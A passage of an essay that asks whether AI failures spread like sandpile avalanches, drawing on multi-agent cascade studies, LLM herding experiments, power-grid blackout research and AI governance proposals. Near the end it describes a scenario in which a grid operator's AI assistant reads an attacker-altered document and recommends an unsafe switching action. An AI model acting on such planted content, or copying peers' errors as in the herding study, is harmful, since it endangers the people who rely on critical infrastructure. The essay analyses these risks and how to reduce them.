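Hendrycks's warning about sudden large failures concerns many systems that respond to one another, so groups of agents are the more relevant case. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, come closest to measuring what the sandpile predicts. They gave groups of 8 to 512 language-model agents coding, planning and question-answering tasks, and recorded about 1.5 million interactions. In their study, a cascade is all the later work that traces back to one agent's initial claim,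 as other agents delegate parts of it, revise it, contradict it or merge it with something else.

The researchers fitted the sizes by the method of Clauset and colleagues. From 8 steps up to the largest cascade, of 1,320 steps, the best fit was a truncated power law,

P(x) ∝ x^(−α) e^(−x/x_c),

in which the exponential factor makes cascades much larger than x_c very rare. It beat both the lognormal and the pure power law, and α was 2.22. By that exponent, cascades at least 100 times larger are about 275 times rarer, even before the cut-off reduces them further. In the simple branching process at its critical point they are only 10 times rarer. The exponents for particular kinds of interaction also varied between 1.82 and 3.07 with the task and the way the researchers connected the agents.

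Venkatesh and Cui say that the groups operate near criticality, but the mechanism they propose can produce a long tail without it. In this mechanism, claims that have already attracted attention attract more, much as well-known websites collect more links. The largest cascade grew roughly as N^0.85, where N is the number of agents. This resembles the test of system size in the rice experiments, but the researchers also gave larger groups more work, and drawing more samples from a long-tailed distribution tends to produce a larger maximum. They calculate that this effect alone would make the largest cascade grow as N^0.82.

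The cascades also measure activity, most of which is useful. But success fell sharply in the most intense runs, which had many contradictions and few merges, and 68% of them failed. This is a reason to worry about very large groups of agents, though the researchers attribute the failures to too little integration and found that prompting agents to merge their work helped.

For errors specifically, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a threshold. An error starts to spread through a group of agents when

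βρ(A) > δ,

where β is the rate at which agents pick up errors from one another, δ is the rate at which they get rid of them, and ρ(A) depends on how densely the agents are connected. If every agent hears from five others, ρ(A) is 5. If agents also drop 30% of their errors in each round, an error spreads once β exceeds 6%. This is the same boundary as a branching ratio of 1. In the experiments, errors quickly saturated groups that were densely connected or had a central hub, and built up more slowly in decentralized ones. Whoever designs the group therefore largely decides which side of the boundary it is on, and nothing in the equation pulls it back.

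A sandpile also needs something to stop it from staying above its critical point, and one large experiment suggests that groups of language models have too little to restrain them in this way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which used 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some agents could see how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in their group.

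Agents who saw the counts followed them, so identical groups ended up with different favourites. When the list also ranked songs by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than the songs' appeal to agents who saw no counts did, in all 13 models. In a similar 2006 experiment with people, later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups. With the models, later choices moved back in some groups and further away in others.

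The comparison with people is loose, because the people listened to music and the models read lyrics. More capable models were also generally less inclined to follow the crowd, so the problem may shrink on simple tasks like this one. The experiment does show that a small early accident can have a large and lasting effect. But Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the groups diverged, not how often cascades of each size occur. Unlike a critical system, a group that locks onto an early favourite also stops being sensitive to small events.

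Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to one another, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. *MoltGraph* (2026) covers 30 days of activity by 11,874 agents and finds that the most prominent 1% account for 29% of engagement. The distributions of connections per agent have long tails, but a pure power law fits them so badly that the paper advises against claiming one. Even a power law in connections would not show that the sizes of cascades follow one.

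Reply threads are closer to cascades, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that most of them are either tiny or wide and shallow, with few long chains. The totals in *MoltGraph*, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments, give a rough branching ratio. The average post or comment drew about 0.64 comments, so the average thread has fewer than three items. This average hides large differences between threads and excludes influence that passes from one thread to another. Still, the ratio looks more like that of a forum where most conversations die out than that of one at a critical point.

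Some work on the dangers of interacting agents uses imagined scenarios instead of measuring cascades. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), for example, describes scenarios in which trading agents destabilize an electricity market or agents gradually create a system of social scoring. Such scenarios can help identify how failures might spread, but not how often they would.

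Records of real AI incidents could be better evidence if they measured each incident on a common scale, such as money lost or the number of systems affected, and traced which failures set off others. Counts alone would not be enough, since reported incidents can rise simply because more people use AI. Even a long tail of losses would be ambiguous, because the same error costs a large bank more than a corner shop, and losses could therefore vary enormously without any failure spreading.

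### Bursts of progress

Hendrycks also sees signs of criticality in the uneven pace of AI research, and the field has had some striking jumps. In the 2012 ImageNet contest for programs that identify objects in photographs, a deep neural network had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. This jump had identifiable causes, including a large collection of labelled photographs and graphics chips fast enough to train a big network on them, whereas the grain that starts a huge avalanche in a sandpile is no different from any other.

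Steady progress can also look like a burst. Suppose the difficulty of a set of problems follows a bell curve, and AI systems improve by half a standard deviation every year. In the year they go from two standard deviations below the average difficulty to one and a half below, they solve about 4% of the problems. In the year they go from the average to half a standard deviation above it, they solve 19%. A burst of solved problems may therefore occur because many of the problems are similarly difficult, even if the rate of improvement has not changed.

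One possible cause of a real acceleration is that AI systems help with the research that improves them. If each advance led on average to more than one further advance of similar importance, the field would be above its critical point, and progress would speed up until something else limited it. Self-organized criticality would require some feedback that slows research after each burst and lets pressure build up again, and small advances would have to set off bursts of every size. Testing this would require a long record of advances, including how important each one was and which earlier ones made it possible.

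## Could large AI failures be predicted or limited if they spread like avalanches?

Engineers have looked for self-organized criticality in power grids since about 2000. Their results are relevant to AI because a grid, unlike a pile of rice, has people who repair it after each failure and want to prevent the next one.

### Power grids and the paradox of prevention

When a transmission line fails, its electricity shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and fail too. How far the failures spread depends on how heavily loaded the lines already were. In *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) report that in several models the risk of a cascade rises sharply at a critical loading, where blackout sizes have a power-law tail.

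Two slow processes could hold a real grid close to that loading. Demand grows by about 2% a year, and operators try to meet it cheaply, which uses up spare capacity. After a blackout, engineers repair the damage, add capacity and change procedures. When spare capacity is low, blackouts are frequent, so upgrades outpace demand. As spare capacity grows, upgrades slow down and demand catches up.

Carreras, Newman and colleagues proposed this mechanism in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (2004) after studying 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. The blackout sizes had a power-law tail, whether measured in customers, power or energy. Bad weather triggered about half of the blackouts, but excluding those did not change the result. The size distribution and the correlations over time also closely matched those of a sandpile model. The researchers had set the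 model's loading rate to match the frequency of blackouts and rescaled the sizes, so the match is only between the shapes of the curves.

Later studies disputed the explanation. Carreras and colleagues had argued that the correlations came from the grid itself, not from whatever triggered the blackouts, because the gaps between blackouts looked random. Weron and Simonsen (2006), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, analysed 19 years of data and found seasonal patterns and more long gaps than random triggers would produce.

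Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. When failures split a grid into islands, the largest city on an island accounts for most of the shortage there. With the exponent of 1.37 that Nesti and colleagues used for cities in their simulations, blackouts at least 100 times larger would be about 550 times rarer, against 10 times in a critical branching process, and the upper end of the real data fits the steeper law better. In their simulation of the German grid, between 90% and 98% of blackouts involved a single split, not a long chain of small steps. (That grid was too small to show the power law itself.)

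If the grid does regulate itself, preventing small failures can backfire. In 2003 Carreras and co-workers tested this in a simulated grid where demand rose and blackouts led to upgrades. If operators could always prevent a blackout when only a few lines were overloaded, small blackouts became rarer but large ones became more frequent. In such a model, the load keeps climbing when there are no small blackouts to prompt upgrades.

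Suppose, for simplicity, that demand adds 100 units of stress to the grid each year. Fifty small blackouts each lead to upgrades that remove one unit, and one large blackout leads to upgrades that remove 50. If operators prevent all the small blackouts and upgrade nothing else, the grid stays in balance only if large blackouts happen twice as often or lead to twice as much work. The paradox disappears if engineers also strengthen the grid after near misses, which Carreras and colleagues say they do, though less intensively than after blackouts.

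### Does competition to deploy AI work the same way?

The counterpart of load would be the amount of important work that companies give to AI systems with little checking. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that economic incentives may lead companies to deploy AI in high-stakes settings without sufficient safeguards. If incidents made companies restore those safeguards for a time, the industry would have the same two-part feedback as the grid. The paradox could also follow, because a company that filters out minor errors may then see so few problems that it gives its systems more authority.

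The comparison with power grids is weakest on speed. A grid's load grows by about 2% a year, and a blackout spreads in less than a day. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year from 2010 to 2024. Computing power is only a rough stand-in for load, but if companies' reliance on AI grows even a fraction as fast, repairs may lag far behind. The industry could then pass through a critical point instead of settling near it.

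If thousands of companies use the same AI model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once, without spreading from one system to the next and perhaps without smaller incidents beforehand. A repair can reach them all just as quickly, whereas engineers have to upgrade a power grid line by line.

A blackout's effects are hard to miss, and US rules require utilities to report one that cuts off more than 50,000 customers for an hour. An AI company, however, may not notice a failure or may have reasons not to disclose it. If the company adds safeguards, some customers may move to a cheaper rival without them, so the total load may change little.

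### Is a large avalanche unpredictable?

Although an avalanche can be any size, someone who can see the grid can sometimes tell that a large one is impossible for the moment. Just after the 3×3 sandpile's avalanche of ten topplings, for example, the next grain could cause one toppling at most. Many people infer from the range of possible sizes that nobody can predict a large avalanche, but much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the grains lie.

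Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy (2008), in *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems*, tested whether this knowledge helps predict avalanches in a real pile. They dropped more than 55,000 steel beads, one at a time, between two vertical glass plates and photographed the pile after each drop. The number of beads that moved followed a power law over most of a thousandfold range. Large avalanches, of more than 100 beads, occurred about once every 26 drops, and the record of earlier avalanches was almost useless for predicting them.

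The arrangement of the beads was more informative. On average, the packing became more disordered over the 50 or so drops before a large avalanche. The researchers defined an alarm that was on whenever the pile was more disordered than it had been 50 drops earlier. It was on 51% of the time and caught 62% of large avalanches, while an alarm on at random for the same share of the time would have caught 51%. The chance of a large avalanche on any one drop was thus about 4.7% with the alarm on and 3.0% with it off. Adding a short alarm after every large avalanche, to allow for aftershocks, raised the share caught to 65%, with the alarms on half the time.

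This is enough to refute the claim that any small slip can grow into a large avalanche at any time, but it makes a poor warning system. Ramos and colleagues seem to have chosen the 50-drop interval from the same record on which they tested the alarm, which may make the alarm look more accurate than it is. An operator could use such a signal to justify a minor precaution, such as postponing a software update, but hardly a shutdown. A similar test for AI would need a measure of the system's condition before a failure, such as how many agents rely on one unchecked claim. Venkatesh and Cui's records of interactions among AI agents might be detailed enough for this.

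Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises and earthquakes, makes a stronger claim for prediction. His paper *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) argues that the largest events often don't belong to the same power law as the smaller ones. He calls these outliers dragon-kings and reports them in six kinds of data, including epileptic seizures, earthquakes and the cracking of materials. They have their own mechanisms, often connected with a tipping point, so they may give advance signs. *Prediction* (2010) contrasts this with the view, which the sandpile model encouraged, that a great earthquake is a small one that "did not stop growing".

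Sornette's financial example depends on what counts as one event. Three successive daily falls of 10% can be counted separately or as a single loss of 27%. If each fall had an independent chance of one in 1,000, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion. Such a run is much more likely when falling prices force indebted investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says that his group issued warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls in Chinese shares. These successes alone don't show how reliable the method is, because that also depends on how many warnings were false and how many crashes the group missed.

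Extrapolating from small AI incidents would underestimate a dragon-king, but such a failure might have a specific cause that people could look for in advance. One candidate is a flaw in a model that thousands of companies share. A list of who uses which model would show that exposure before anything failed.

### Different mechanisms call for different remedies

If failures spread by simple branching, cutting the branching ratio σ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the average cascade from 100 failures to 10. It reduces the largest cascades even more. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for many independent, unlikely events), cascade sizes follow a power law only up to roughly 2/(1 − σ)², and larger cascades quickly become very rare. The same cut lowers this limit from about 20,000 failures to about 200. Cutting the ratio from 0.5 to 0.4 has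 much less effect, reducing the average cascade only from 2 failures to about 1.7.

A new check between agents gives a lasting benefit if the network has no tendency to return to its critical point. But if competition keeps pushing the network back, companies will respond to fewer failures by connecting more agents or removing other checks, until the ratio is close to 1 again. In that case regulators have to change the competitive pressure, for instance by requiring every company to do a minimum level of checking.

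In *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters*, Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan (2025) simulated a related remedy for US air traffic. In their model, an airport fails when its stress reaches a threshold, then passes a fixed share of that stress to other airports. When the share was 50%, no cascade reached more than 16 airports under any of the route arrangements tested. At higher shares, the arrangement began to affect how far cascades spread.

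| Layout of routes | Large cascades, 75% passed on | Large cascades, 99% passed on | System-wide cascades, 99% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and spoke | 6.4% | over 56% | 37.1% |
| Direct routes between many airports | 7.7% | over 56% | 61.6% |
| Separate regions with few links | 2.0% | 56.7% | 32.7% |

Separating the regions helped at 75% but did little to prevent large cascades at 99%. The study's evidence that real air traffic is critical is weak, because it rests mainly on a straight line through a log-log plot. The simulation is more useful for comparing remedies. In a group of AI agents, passing on less stress could mean that an agent that can't finish a task stops and reports the problem instead of handing the whole task to its neighbours.

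Cutting links does not always make large cascades rarer, though. In 2012 Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht ran the sandpile model on pairs of connected networks, some of them based on real power grids. Adding a few links between two separate networks made the largest cascades in each one rarer, because each could pass some of its load to the other. Adding many links made large cascades more likely again, because failures had more ways to spread between the networks and every new link raised the total load that the pair could hold. The benefit of a few links depends on the other network having something like spare capacity, so two AI systems that merely copy each other's errors would not benefit.

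Another approach is to set off small avalanches on purpose. Daniel Cajueiro and Roberto Andrade showed in 2010 that triggering well-chosen small and medium avalanches makes large ones rarer in sandpile models, much as controlled burning removes fuel from a forest. Making an AI system fail on purpose doesn't remove anything comparable by itself, so it helps only if somebody repairs the weaknesses it exposes.

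Power laws can also arise from good design. In 1999 Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed a mechanism called highly optimized tolerance, in which designers with limited resources put most of their protection where they expect trouble. Suppose failures are 100 times as likely to start in region A as in region B, and the damage from a failure is inversely proportional to the number of barriers in its region. Average damage is lowest when barriers are proportional to the square root of the likelihood, so A gets ten times as many as B. If a failure in A does 1 unit of damage, one in B does 10, and the average is about 1.1. If the same barriers were spread evenly, every failure would do about 1.8 units. The optimized design does less damage on average than the even one while the forecast holds, but over five times as much if failures start in B instead.

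An AI company that trains a model mainly against known attacks could end up in this position. It would do better to test the model against unfamiliar attacks and give up some efficiency to protect areas where it expects no trouble. Lowering the branching ratio would not be the obvious remedy.

These mechanisms can be hard to tell apart in blackout data. Stubna and Fowler fitted the 1984–1998 data with a model of highly optimized tolerance, while Carreras and colleagues fitted the same data with a sandpile model. The advice changes again under Nesti and colleagues' explanation. They expect upgrades to make large blackouts only modestly rarer, and suggest spending on local generation and storage to help customers cope with those that happen.

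### A threshold model of AI catastrophe

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a long-tailed distribution of losses from a sudden change in an AI system. The model has a control parameter α that fluctuates at random. Perrier does not specify what α measures, but it could be computing power, a system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks. Below a threshold α_c, the system stays in a safe state and the loss Y is zero. Above it, the system moves to a harmful state x, and the loss grows with x, for example as x^p.

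Perrier's working example is a fold, a threshold at which a stable state appears or vanishes. It uses the function

V(x) = x³ − αx,

which works like a landscape in which the system rolls downhill and rests at the bottom of a valley. The slope, 3x² − α, is zero at the bottom, which puts the valley at x = √(α/3). The valley exists only when α is above zero, so zero is the threshold. Writing δ for the distance above the threshold, we get

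Y ∝ δ^(p/2).

Just above the threshold, then, the loss is close to zero. But Perrier's main theorem assumes that x grows without limit as α comes down towards the threshold, which is the opposite. (One could turn the fold round, so that the safe state vanishes and the system jumps to a distant one. The loss would then jump too, but to a finite value.)

With a fold, a long tail in the losses has to come from the distribution of α. If p is 2, the loss is proportional to δ, so their distributions have the same shape. If the chance that δ exceeds some value falls exponentially with that value, so does the chance of a large loss. If it falls as the inverse square, doubling the size of a loss makes the chance of exceeding it four times smaller. If δ has a maximum, so does the loss. Perrier's later equations make this dependence explicit, since they give a long tail only when the distribution of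 α has a suitable tail.

A response that really does diverge is different. Suppose Y = δ^(−q), so that the loss becomes enormous just above the threshold. It exceeds y only when δ is less than y^(−1/q). If α is about equally likely to land anywhere in that narrow strip, the chance of landing there is proportional to its width, and

P(Y > y) ∝ y^(−1/q).

This is a power law, even if α follows an ordinary bell curve.

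Cascades have a diverging response of this kind, but below their critical point, because the average cascade size, 1/(1 − σ), grows without limit as the branching ratio σ rises to 1. If a network's branching ratio drifts from week to week and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1, its average cascade size exceeds 100 in one week out of ten and 1,000 in one week out of a hundred. The drift produces a power law without self-organization.

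A cap on α also caps the loss in the case of a fold, but when the response diverges, safety depends on the distance from the threshold. Perrier's advice to monitor critical parameters and keep them away from their thresholds is sensible in both cases, but somebody must first find out which parameter matters for a real AI system and where its threshold lies.

### Proposals for governing AI as a complex system

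Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, want regulators to be able to intervene early and on a large scale, revise rules as conditions change, and act on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when interim tests show a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. Their main argument is that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burdens of early safeguards only add up. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is.

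This reasoning is strongest above the critical point. If each failure causes two more an hour later, a ten-hour delay raises the number of new failures per hour from one to 1,024. Below the critical point, each chain of failures dies out however long the regulator waits. Kolt and colleagues allow for this by telling regulators to ask first whether a risk is likely to spread fast and exponentially. Their claim about early safeguards is less secure, because the benefits lost by delaying a useful technology can also multiply when other inventions depend on it.

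Adaptive rules have a weakness that can be seen in the power grid. If regulators tighten the rules after accidents and relax them in quiet years, this feedback could hold a system near its critical point. Near misses and measured branching ratios would be better triggers for changing the rules than accidents. Flexible rules can also be easy to undo. In January 2025, for example, President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI.

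*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and hospitals. Only 23 of these deal with failures that spread between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities for attackers and defenders, and the reviewers call the evidence on such spread sparse. In one of their scenarios, a grid operator's AI assistant reads a document an attacker has altered and recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, in a hurry, accepts the recommendation, and other automated tools reuse the same false information.

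For high-risk uses, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits what an AI system can do, what it can connect to and how much damage it can cause. The assistant might be able to read the grid's data but not operate its switches, and a person would approve each action. This should lower the branching ratio if the person has time to check and doesn't simply trust the machine. They also want operators to keep inventories of the models, data and services their AI systems depend on. An inventory would help with the simultaneous failures that limits on spreading can't stop, though they point out that knowing where a component came from doesn't prove it behaves safely.

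The reviewers would judge a detection system by the time from the start of a failure to its containment, as well as by its accuracy. If failures double every hour, containing them after five hours instead of ten means 32 new failures in the last hour instead of 1,024. Automating the response saves time, but automatic protection systems can react to one another and amplify a disturbance. They therefore also recommend exercises in which staff practise running a service without its AI, which would help with a large failure whatever its cause.
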